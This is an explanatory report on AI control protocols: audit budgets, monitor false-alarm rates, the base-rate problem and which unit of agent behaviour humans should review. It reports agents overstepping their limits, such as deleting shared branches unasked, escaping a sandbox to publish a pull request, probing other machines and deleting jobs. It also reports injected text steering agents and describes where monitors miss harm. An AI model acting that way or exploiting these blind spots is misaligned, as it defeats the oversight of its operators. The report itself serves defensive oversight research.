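# Action granularity, audit budgets and human review in AI control protocols

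## Audit budgets and what they assume about an action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, placing orders on a market or moving the joints of a robot. Organisations that run agents seldom have enough staff to check everything the agents do, so software scores the behaviour for signs of harm and people examine a small share of it. The audit budget is the amount of human review available, and how much safety it provides depends heavily on what counts as one action. The best-documented examples concern agents that write code, where an action is usually a line of text that an engineer can read. By contrast, a reviewer who looks at a single command to a robot's elbow learns almost nothing.

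### Agent, monitor and reviewer

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The model plans a step, takes it, reads the result and repeats until it finishes the task or has to ask a person. An action is the smallest output of this loop that takes effect, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions during a task.

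A monitor is an automatic system that scores the agent's behaviour for signs of harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the trajectory it reads, when it reads, and the function that turns what it reads into a suspicion score. Their scores run from 1 to 10. The operator picks a threshold, and a score that reaches it produces a flag, which is a decision to send something for further review. A lower threshold catches more harm but also sends more harmless work to the reviewers. An audit is a person's examination of part of the agent's behaviour, before or after it takes effect.

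A control protocol is a set of rules for monitoring, reviewing and limiting an agent, designed to work even if the agent is untrustworthy. It lets the agent do useful work while people review a small share of its behaviour.

Budgets come in several forms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors a fixed number of audits per period and wide discretion over which components, experiments or modifications to examine. Pramod and colleagues use a rate. Their monitor may flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts, because the people running it can handle only so many false alarms. Converting a rate into hours of work requires the number of items and the time a person needs for each. Both depend on the unit of review, the piece of behaviour that a reviewer judges as one thing. It can be a single command, a code change that took forty commands,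 or a whole task. In Anthropic's Plan Mode, the unit is the agent's plan, which the user approves once before the work starts instead of approving every step.

### One command on its way to a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands one at a time, and they accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement, auto mode, in which a classifier handles most approvals. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026, according to The AI Marketing Collective's *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026).

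Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a code project on their own machine. The agent instead lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic took this case from its own incident log. Before the command runs, the software checks whether it uses a tool on a list of those that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, or only edits a file inside the project folder. Deleting branches on a shared server does neither, so the command goes to the classifier, which is the monitor here.

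The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations of them. Its first stage returns only yes or no, in effect a suspicion score with two values. Anthropic tuned this stage to err towards blocking, and on real commands from the company's employees it flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Flagged commands go to a second stage instead of a human reviewer. This stage reasons at length about the same input and reduces the false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but it also releases some commands that the first stage had rightly stopped. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the full pipeline missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the first stage alone. The sample is small, but the direction of the trade-off is clear enough.

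If the second stage upholds the flag, the deletion does not happen. The agent receives a refusal with a reason and looks for another way to do the task. The agent stops and the user decides only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

Very few actions reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for a similar arrangement around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent may work freely. A separate agent reviewed only the other 720, which were boundary actions, meaning that their effects leave the agent's workspace or cannot easily be undone. It refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so a person decided on 3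 of the 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the configuration.

### Holding an action back, or examining it afterwards

Both products hold the action until the review is over. AI companies also review the actions of their internal agents afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how monitors read transcripts of what the agents have done and flag suspicious activity, and how human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. Because the action has already taken effect, the delay matters a good deal, and GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection.

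In one transcript from the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A flag at message 25 prevents the theft, but a flag at message 71 is too late even if it is accurate. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the harm.

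Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled tool calls (individual uses of software tools by agents) as irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and the sample covers only one company's customers. Still, it suggests that in ordinary office and coding work, reviewers can often fix problems even if they review the actions an hour late. Late review also lets them read the whole trajectory, including the agent's actions inside the sandbox, which review at the boundary does not cover.

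### Four assumptions about an action

Three systems make the difficulties concrete.

A coding agent works in a terminal, where it runs a command or edits a file and reads the result before taking the next step. Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

A trading program sends orders to a market, and each order specifies what to buy or sell and how much. Anthropic looked at its customers' tool calls and found agents placing cryptocurrency trades for profit, but it could not tell whether the trades were real.

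A robot arm can run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Such an arm receives dozens of motor commands a second. In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), each command consists of six numbers for the hand's next small movement and one instruction to the gripper, and a new command is due every 50 milliseconds.

A rule such as "people review one action in a hundred" assumes that actions are few enough to count, separate from one another, understandable on their own, and slow enough to wait for human review. A coding agent's actions roughly meet these conditions, which is probably why the rule sounds natural.

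Actions are especially hard to count when the agent is a robot. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot maker Figure describes its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, and counts 61 actions. However, one layer of the control software sets joint targets 200 times a second, or 48,000 times over the task, and the layer below sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second, or 240,000 times. One per cent of the actions could therefore be less than one action or as many as 2,400, depending on the layer, and a reviewer would learn little about the task from 2,400 scattered actuator commands. Software agents' actions can also be hard to review individually. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Anthropic's data are consistent with this, with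 some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, though experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

The assumption that actions can be judged separately fails when the harm comes from their combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for very long tasks, whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. In part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a user divides a harmful goal into between three and thirteen requests, none of which achieves it alone. Reviewing more single actions does not help much here, because if no action is harmful by itself, a reviewer could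 examine every one in isolation and correctly pass them all. The same limit applies to Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible tool calls, since Anthropic had to assess each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how the calls combined.

Whether a person can understand an action on its own depends partly on how it is recorded. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested an automatic gate that selects which of an agent's actions a language model should examine more closely. The gate missed some unsafe runs that a full inspection caught, partly because the log identified each click by the number of the page element and omitted the text on the button or link. A click on element 47 could confirm a payment or close a pop-up. Shell commands are clearer, but they are not always self-explanatory. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user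 never mentioned that job, a reviewer can't tell from the command whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this gap in its classifier, which does not receive the results of earlier commands because they can contain hostile instructions.

The last assumption, that the action can wait, matters only when review holds the action back. A deletion can wait in a queue for an hour, but a robot arm reaching for a moving object can fail after a much shorter delay. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added controlled delays to the time a model needs to compute its next movements, in simulated tasks such as setting a bowl down on a moving plate. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success in one task from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent, and in another from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent. Success fell partly because the target had moved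 since the camera image was taken, and partly because the arm stops while it waits. Having a person approve each movement would cause both problems, with delays far longer than 100 milliseconds. When nothing else in the scene is moving, a delay mostly just makes the task take longer. Whether an action can wait therefore depends at least as much on the surroundings as on the agent.

Models that control robots commonly produce an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands computed at once. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts a typical chunk at half a second to two seconds, and the model does not respond to new camera input during the part that the robot executes. Even a whole chunk is a very short unit for a human to review.

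### Frequency, fineness and readability

The robot arm acts often, its actions are tiny, and no single action is meaningful to a person. These three properties pose separate problems, and other systems have only some of them, but they are easy to mistake for one problem in the arm because they occur together.

Frequency is the number of actions that take effect in a given time. A hundred coding agents working in parallel produce a hundred times as many commands as one, but the commands are no larger or harder to read. A trading program may also place orders faster than anyone can read them, yet each order is a complete transaction that a person could understand, even if its purpose is clear only from the orders around it.

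Fineness is the number of pieces a given stretch of behaviour is divided into. Helix 02 makes the same movements whether one describes them as 61 actions or as 240,000 commands. Sending a robot arm its commands at a tenth of the usual rate would lower their frequency but not their fineness, because each command would still cover the same small part of the movement. Software actions can also be grouped differently, though to a lesser degree. A programmer can join several shell commands with "&&" so that they run in order, and Anthropic's classifier treats the whole chain as one action. The people who design the review choose the grouping, and they can change it without changing the agent.

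Readability is whether a person can tell what a single piece does by looking at it. It does not follow from how fast the agent acts or how finely its actions are divided. The clicks logged by element number came from an agent that was not especially fast and whose actions were not finely divided. Reviewers still could not have told which button the agent pressed by taking more time or by reading the clicks in batches of fifty, but they could have if the log had recorded the button's text.

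## Calculating what a fixed amount of review can catch

How often an agent acts and how finely people divide its behaviour both affect the number of reviewers it needs. For any unit of review, the workload is:

reviewer minutes per hour = units per hour × share flagged × minutes per review

Dividing the minutes of review needed per hour by 60 gives the number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment. In an invented example, a coding agent issues 100 commands an hour, the monitor flags 1 per cent of them, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each flag. That makes one flag and half a minute of work per hour, so one reviewer can cover 120 agents. A robot that receives 50 commands a second, also an invented figure, gets 180,000 an hour. At the same flag rate and review time, that produces 1,800 flags and 900 minutes of review every hour, so each robot needs 15 full-time reviewers while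 it runs.

The result is just as sensitive to the share of actions flagged. If people reviewed the false alarms from Anthropic's command classifier at the same pace, one reviewer could cover 14 coding agents at the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, or 300 at the final rate of 0.4 per cent.

Choosing a larger unit reduces the robot's review load only if the monitor scores the larger units too. With a one-second action chunk as the unit, the robot produces 3,600 units an hour. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of them and each review takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can cover three robots. If the monitor instead flags 1 per cent of single commands, and a chunk goes to review whenever any of its 50 commands is flagged, about 40 per cent of chunks need review, assuming the flags fall independently. The robot then still needs 12 reviewers. False flags probably cluster on neighbouring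 commands, which would reduce that number somewhat.

The formula gives an average, and a reviewer with 120 agents has no spare time when flags arrive in a burst. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects public figures on how AI companies review their internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 200 full-time staff, assuming five minutes each. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency.

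Reading is also only part of the delay. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a capacity limit for each reviewer and each level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the operator does none of these, reviews will in practice get shorter, because minutes per review is the only other term in the formula that can change.

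### Rare harm and false alarms

Reviewers spend most of this time on harmless actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones produces about 10,009 flags, only 9 of which are for harmful actions. At 30 seconds per flag, review takes 83 hours, or more than nine hours for each harmful action flagged.

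The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of all units that are harmful. If p is the base rate, d the share of harmful units that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless units that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of flags that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the real flags. In the example, catching every harmful action would add one real flag, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would remove about 9,000 false ones.

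Computer security researchers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. The classic statement of it, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), concerns the automatic search of computer logs for signs of a break-in. It assumes a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector misses nothing, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. The detection rate matters much less, since a detector that catches only 70 per cent of intrusive records would still be right in 58 per cent of its alarms at the stricter false-alarm rate.

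Axelsson worried more about whether the security officer would keep trusting the alarms than about the workload. His installation had one officer, who probably had other duties, and he expected the officer to start ignoring alarms if most were false, even if there was time to investigate them all. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took them to suggest that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. In the example with a million actions, 99.9 per cent of the alarms are false.

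Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that people in the field still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) described a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They nevertheless advised accepting the false positives and having analysts sift through them, because tightening the detector risks missing real attacks.

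That advice suits an organisation with analysts to spare. When the amount of review is fixed, a more sensitive monitor can lead reviewers to find fewer unsafe runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the full audit of every action flagged 81.5 per cent of unsafe runs and 11.8 per cent of safe ones. The gated audit, which covered only the actions that the automatic gate selected, flagged 72.8 and 5.9 per cent. About nine flags in ten were correct with either method, because more than half of the test runs were unsafe. If only 100 runs in 100,000 are unsafe, the full audit produces about 11,900 flags, and staff who read 1,000 of them at random see about 7 unsafe runs. The gated audit flags fewer unsafe runs, but it produces only about 6,000 flags in total, so a random 1,000 of them include about 12 unsafe runs. The size of this advantage is uncertain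 because the false-alarm rates come from only 68 safe runs, of which the full audit flagged 8 and the gated audit 4.

A limit on false alarms can also rule out a monitor. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor's scores take only a limited number of values, so a suitable threshold may not exist. If 3 per cent of harmless transcripts receive the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag at least 3 per cent of harmless transcripts. An operator with enough staff to review only 1 per cent of them can't use that monitor as it is.

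Review can be worthwhile even when a high share of flags are false alarms, because the harm it prevents may far outweigh the time spent checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) quantifies this trade-off in an experiment where AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of the drafts contained an error. By the same reasoning, nine hours of review per real flag is worthwhile if the harmful action would have wiped a company's customer records, but excessive if it would have misnamed a file.

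Another answer is to wait rather than act on each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable when an agent's actions can be undone, but not when the agent is about to take a boundary action.

The base rate changes with the unit of review. Suppose the million actions belong to 1,000 tasks of 1,000 steps each, and the 10 harmful actions fall in 10 different tasks. Then 1 task in 100 is harmful, compared with 1 action in 100,000. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones would produce 9 real flags and about 10 false ones. People could review those 19 tasks in just over three hours at ten minutes each, compared with 83 hours for the flagged single actions. Such a monitor is much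 harder to build, because it may raise only one false flag per 100,000 harmless steps, whereas the monitor of single actions could raise one per 100. If the harm is spread over every step of the ten tasks, the base rate is 1 per cent for both actions and tasks.

### From a harmful unit to a reviewer who recognises it

A correct flag achieves nothing if no one reads it, or if the person who reads it sees nothing wrong. The probability that review catches one particular harmful unit is therefore a chain of three terms:

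probability of being flagged × probability of reaching a person × recognition rate

The recognition rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a harmful unit judges it harmful. If, to use invented values, the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful units, people read 10 per cent of those flags, and the recognition rate is 80 per cent, then review catches 7.2 per cent of harmful units, although the monitor and the reviewers both perform well. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 8 per cent, while doubling the number of flags that people read would raise it to 14.4 per cent. Without adding staff, an operator can also increase the chance that a flagged harmful unit is read, for example by sampling consequential actions more heavily or by adding up suspicion scores over a task.

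The first term depends on whether the monitor sees the unit at all. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's monitoring, Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 25, 5, 0.2 or 0.02 per cent of others. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the probability of catching harm in a single transcript cannot exceed 0.2 per cent, however good the monitor and the reviewers are. Harm that continues over many transcripts is easier to find. If the sampling is independent, the monitor has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 500 transcripts. Some activity is not monitored at all. The same post describes an unmonitored agent that deleted many computing jobs, and people learned of it from the deletion.

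The 50 transcripts out of 100,000 that people read at Anthropic are what remains after automatic filtering, so the middle term is not the 0.05 per cent it would be if they were drawn at random. If the filter is good, a seriously harmful transcript may be very likely to reach a person, but if it has a blind spot, the probability for some kinds of harm may be close to zero. There is little evidence either way. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it had not run extensive evaluations of the summarising and human review steps. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic also said that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones.

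Multiplying the three terms assumes that they are independent, which may not be true. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets worse as flags accumulate. The reviewer recognises everything up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability reaches that minimum at the 65th. Turan applied the model to 125 actions of coding agents, which he chose for their difficulty and labelled himself. When he sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, he sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 50, full review also let more dangerous actions through than the best setting did, at 39 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

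The decline follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to real people, so the percentages are not estimates of how human reviewers perform. The simulation does show how an operator who assumes a constant recognition rate will overestimate safety if real reviewers tire. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises the first term of the chain, which increases the calculated safety, but the extra flags also reduce the third term, which the operator has held constant.

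Recognition also depends on the time a reviewer spends on each unit. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup raised the catch rate by 32 percentage points, and each later one added about 8 or 9. Given nine lookups and nine defective drafts, one lookup on each would catch about three defects, whereas nine lookups on a single draft would catch one. The experiment used only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups and did not test people. If human reviewers show a similar curve, though, a recognition rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many minutes they spent on each unit.

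### Two ways to spend five minutes per task

Whether reviewers should use those minutes on single steps or whole tasks depends on the form of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent performs tasks of 1,000 steps and the audit budget allows an average of five reviewer minutes per task. Reviewers could look at ten steps from every task for 30 seconds each, or they could read half of the tasks in full, at ten minutes each.

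Suppose first that the harm is spread over all 1,000 steps, as when an agent slowly skews an analysis through many small choices in the same direction. One of these choices alone gives a reviewer very little evidence of harm, so let the recognition rate for a step be 0.001. Reviewing ten random steps then catches the harm with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. Even this figure is generous if the reviewer also objects by mistake to one harmless step in a thousand, because an objection is then no evidence that the task is harmful. A reviewer who reads the whole task can see the direction of the choices. If the recognition rate for a whole task is 0.8, reading half of the tasks catches 40 per cent of the harmful ones.

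Now suppose the harm is a single obvious step, such as a command that sends a password file to an outside address. The monitor has a 0.9 probability of ranking that step among the ten most suspicious in its task, and a reviewer who looks at it has a 0.8 probability of recognising it. Reading the top ten steps of every task therefore catches 72 per cent of these steps. Someone who reads 1,000 steps in ten minutes has 0.6 seconds for each and can easily miss the command. If that reader's probability of noticing it is 0.3, reading half of the tasks in full catches 15 per cent.

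| How the reviewers spend an average of five minutes per task (all values invented) | Harm spread over 1,000 steps | Harm in one plain step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random steps from every task | 1% | 0.8% |
| The ten steps that the monitor ranks highest | 1% | 72% |
| Half of the tasks, read whole | 40% | 15% |

The table separates the effect of the monitor's ranking from the effect of the review unit, which the examples change together. Random steps do badly against both forms of harm, so the 72 per cent depends as much on the ranking as on reviewing single steps. The ranking doesn't help with spread-out harm as long as the recognition rate stays at 0.001 for whichever steps the monitor picks. A monitor could also help with whole-task review. If it placed 90 per cent of harmful tasks in the half that people read, they would catch 72 per cent of the spread-out harm and 27 per cent of the single-step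 harm. Whole tasks would still be the better unit for spread-out harm, and single steps for single-step harm.

The best unit of review therefore depends on the form of the harm. The first result is robust, since reviewers would have to recognise about 5 per cent of the spread-out steps, fifty times the assumed rate, for reading ten steps to work as well as reading half of the tasks whole. The second result depends more on the monitor. If the monitor put the harmful step in its top ten less than about 19 per cent of the time, reading whole tasks would be better for that kind of harm too.

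An operator who does not know which form of harm to expect can divide the budget. If a random 26 per cent of tasks get the ten-step check and half of the rest are read whole, review catches about 30 per cent of either kind of harm. That is well below the best result in each column, but it avoids leaving either kind with only a 1 or 15 per cent chance of being caught. When an agent may not be trustworthy, the lower of the two chances matters more than the average, because the agent might choose the form of harm that reviewers are worse at finding.

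An operator could replace some of the invented numbers with real ones from its logs: how many units the agent produces, what share the monitor flags, how long reviewers take and how many flags they read. The operator would need test cases in which it already knows where the harm is to measure the monitor's detection rate, the chance that the monitor ranks a harmful step in the top ten, and the recognition rates for steps and for whole tasks. It would have to measure these separately for spread-out and single-step harm, with reviewers working at their normal speed and load.

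The base rate is the hardest to establish, because the operator can count only the harm that someone has found, but a random sample can set an upper limit on it. If reviewers examine 300,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harm, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 in a million are harmful. This limit holds only if the reviewers would have recognised every harmful action in the sample. At 30 seconds per action, the review takes 2,500 hours.

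## Choosing the unit that a person reviews

An operator could ask people to review any of several units between a single step and a whole task. Larger units give reviewers more context but usually reach them later. Review time also varies, depending mostly on how much there is to read. This section assumes that a reviewer reads 300 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. That is about 225 words a minute, a normal speed for prose, though logs may be slower to understand or quicker to skim.

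### Four tests of a usable unit

A reviewer has to be able to state what the unit will change in the world if it goes ahead, such as "This customer receives a refund of £40". No one can state the effect of a single command to a robot's elbow, or of a click logged only by number.

The reviewer also has to be able to compare the effect with what someone authorised. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public site GitHub. It followed the benchmark's instructions and got out of its sandbox to do so. A reviewer who saw the pull request next to those instructions would probably have passed it, because only OpenAI's instruction to post to Slack showed that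 it was unauthorised.

Someone must also be able to stop or reverse an action's effect in time. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox as reversible. One action can have both kinds of effect. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. Closing it withdrew the proposal but couldn't undo the disclosure, so a useful review had to come before the model published anything.

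The agent must not be able to redefine the unit's boundaries, because it could then choose which actions a reviewer sees together. Software outside the agent can set more reliable boundaries, such as the moment a command runs, the moment a message leaves the network, or the end of an hour. If reviewers read only the agent's own summary of a task, the agent still controls what they know about it, even if it cannot change where the task starts and stops.

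### Commands and boundary actions

A person can read most shell commands in under a minute and stop them before they run. The effect is often clear from the text, as with a command that deletes a named folder. The reviewer can't see why the agent is deleting the folder, whether the user asked for it, or what the agent did with the contents beforehand. It is fairly clear where one command ends and the next begins, because the software receives each command separately. However, a command that starts a script does whatever the script contains, and the agent may have written the script an hour earlier, so the reviewer has to read the script as well.

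A boundary action shown with its history gives the reviewer much of the information that a command alone lacks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies these actions by their possible effect rather than by a list of tools. A message or tool call counts if it can change another system or send information to someone, if it can create, edit or delete something that remains after the run, or if it delivers a final result. A search that only reads files does not count. Neither does handing work to a helper agent, although the helper's own messages and changes do.

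Liu and colleagues applied this definition to 958 recorded runs of Claude Code and Codex. A language model proposed the boundary actions, and code checked that each one matched a recorded message or tool call word for word. This produced 3,112 boundary actions, or about three per run, compared with about 25 tool calls per run.

For each action, the reviewer receives the initial context, the history and the full pending action, including its recipient, amount or text. The initial context contains the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and memory, and its tools and permissions. The history contains every earlier message, tool call and result, including those of helper agents. Liu and colleagues leave out the agent's private reasoning because different systems record it inconsistently. The reviewer sees a file's contents only if the agent opened the file, so they would not see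 an unopened document that contradicts the action.

Suppose a customer service agent is about to refund £40. The command looks normal, and the amount matches the order. But a reviewer who has the history of the run can see that, twenty steps before, the agent read a record of an earlier refund for the same order. The reviewer is still deciding on one small action, but the evidence can come from anywhere in the run.

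In Liu and colleagues' tests, a language model reviewed each pending action. It first listed what the user had asked for, quoting the request. It then split the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traced each part to the passage that supplied it and to whatever had led the agent to choose it. Code checked that the quoted passages existed. The model blocked the action if outside material had significantly changed a part without support in the request, and that material either had no authority to direct the agent or conflicted with other evidence.

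In half of the runs, text planted in the agent's materials had drawn it towards a goal that its user had not set. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, the method blocked 86 per cent of the actions that advanced such a goal and 6 to 8 per cent of the others. With GPT-5.5, the corresponding figures were 89 and 22 per cent on the Claude Code runs and 68 and 14 per cent on the Codex runs, so the choice of reviewing model matters a good deal. The reasoning about each part also matters. A simpler rule that blocked every action containing something from an outside source would have stopped 84 to 100 per cent of the harmless actions, because agents read the same kinds of files in normal work.

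These figures come from recorded runs, with labels that Liu and colleagues assigned themselves, and they exclude any boundary action that the identifying model overlooked. The method did worst on tasks in which the agent reviewed code, catching between 33 and 78 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. In about a third of those misses, the method failed to trace the harm through the history, typically because it did not connect the final message to a corrupted report the agent had written earlier. Liu and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who might find such connections more easily or might lose track sooner.

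Including the history makes each review longer. Liu and colleagues excluded one existing monitor because its limit of 4,096 tokens, about 14 minutes of reading for a person, could not hold a complete unit. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a similar arrangement in a simulated retail back office, where a supervising model saw the run so far before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and final completion. An average run had 17 of these checkpoints. The failed runs averaged about 14,300 tokens, which would take a person about 48 minutes to read. One reviewer who follows such a run from start to finish reads it once, but if a different reviewer takes each of 17 evenly spaced checkpoints and reads the history from the beginning, the total is about seven hours. Operators who use this unit should therefore send all the boundary actions of a run to the same reviewer where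 possible.

### Plans and finished code changes

The reviewer sees a proposed plan before the agent acts on it. A plan of 600 tokens takes two minutes to read, and the reviewer can compare it with the request. A trading firm reviews this kind of unit when it approves a strategy and then lets a program place the orders. The main weakness is that the plan describes only what the agent intends, or claims to intend. It can't cover what the agent will find later, and the agent chooses what to leave out. A separate problem is that users nearly always accepted command prompts and may not read plans any more closely.

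Approval of a plan is also a weaker safeguard on longer tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the long-running model specifically to remember them better. An operator can reduce the risk by having software compare later actions with the plan. If the plan names two folders and one database, the software can require a new approval when the agent tries to open a third folder. A plan without such checks fails the test of firm edges, because nothing prevents the agent from doing more than it proposed.

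A finished code change is harder for the agent to misrepresent, because version control software shows every line that differs from the previous version, whatever the agent writes in its description. A change of 400 lines at ten tokens a line takes about 13 minutes to read once, even if the agent needed several hours and hundreds of commands to produce it. Reviewers can judge the result and test it before it becomes part of the product. However, they can't see which approaches the agent tried and abandoned, or any actions that left no trace in the code, such as reading a password file or sending data to another machine.

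If a change stays inside the company until someone accepts it, the reviewer can still stop it. The pull request in OpenAI's account was already public by the time anyone could review it, so rejecting it could not undo the disclosure. The agent also has some control over where one change ends and the next begins, because it can divide its work into several changes that each look sensible. Reviewers can counter this by comparing the whole product with the version from a week earlier, though that comparison is much longer.

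### Whole tasks

A reviewer who sees the whole task can judge where the steps lead. In some incidents, OpenAI's long-running model reached an unacceptable outcome through steps that looked acceptable. OpenAI then paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it finds signs that the model is crossing a limit the user set. The user can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

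The decision therefore does not have to wait until the task is over. OpenAI's monitor resembles review at a boundary action because both use the full history to decide what happens next. But with the monitor, nobody has to identify the right moment in advance, so it can react to a pattern among steps that never leave the sandbox. The user still has to work out what the pattern is, perhaps from hours of activity.

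OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved before. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were all of low severity. It published no catch or false-alarm rates. The replays did not necessarily repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach those of other employees. The low severity rating may partly reflect that failure, but a similar attempt could succeed.

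OpenAI restored limited access and says that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but a main source of the evidence is the monitors themselves. The first version of the monitoring was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less. Without published rates, outsiders can't tell how many more actions it misses as a result.

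Canale and Soulis compared review of finished tasks with live review, using the same failed runs. In one version, a model read the finished run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any single action. In the other, a model followed the run live without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action at a checkpoint. They scored each replacement by how much it raised the agent's success rate compared with a rerun from the same point with the original action.

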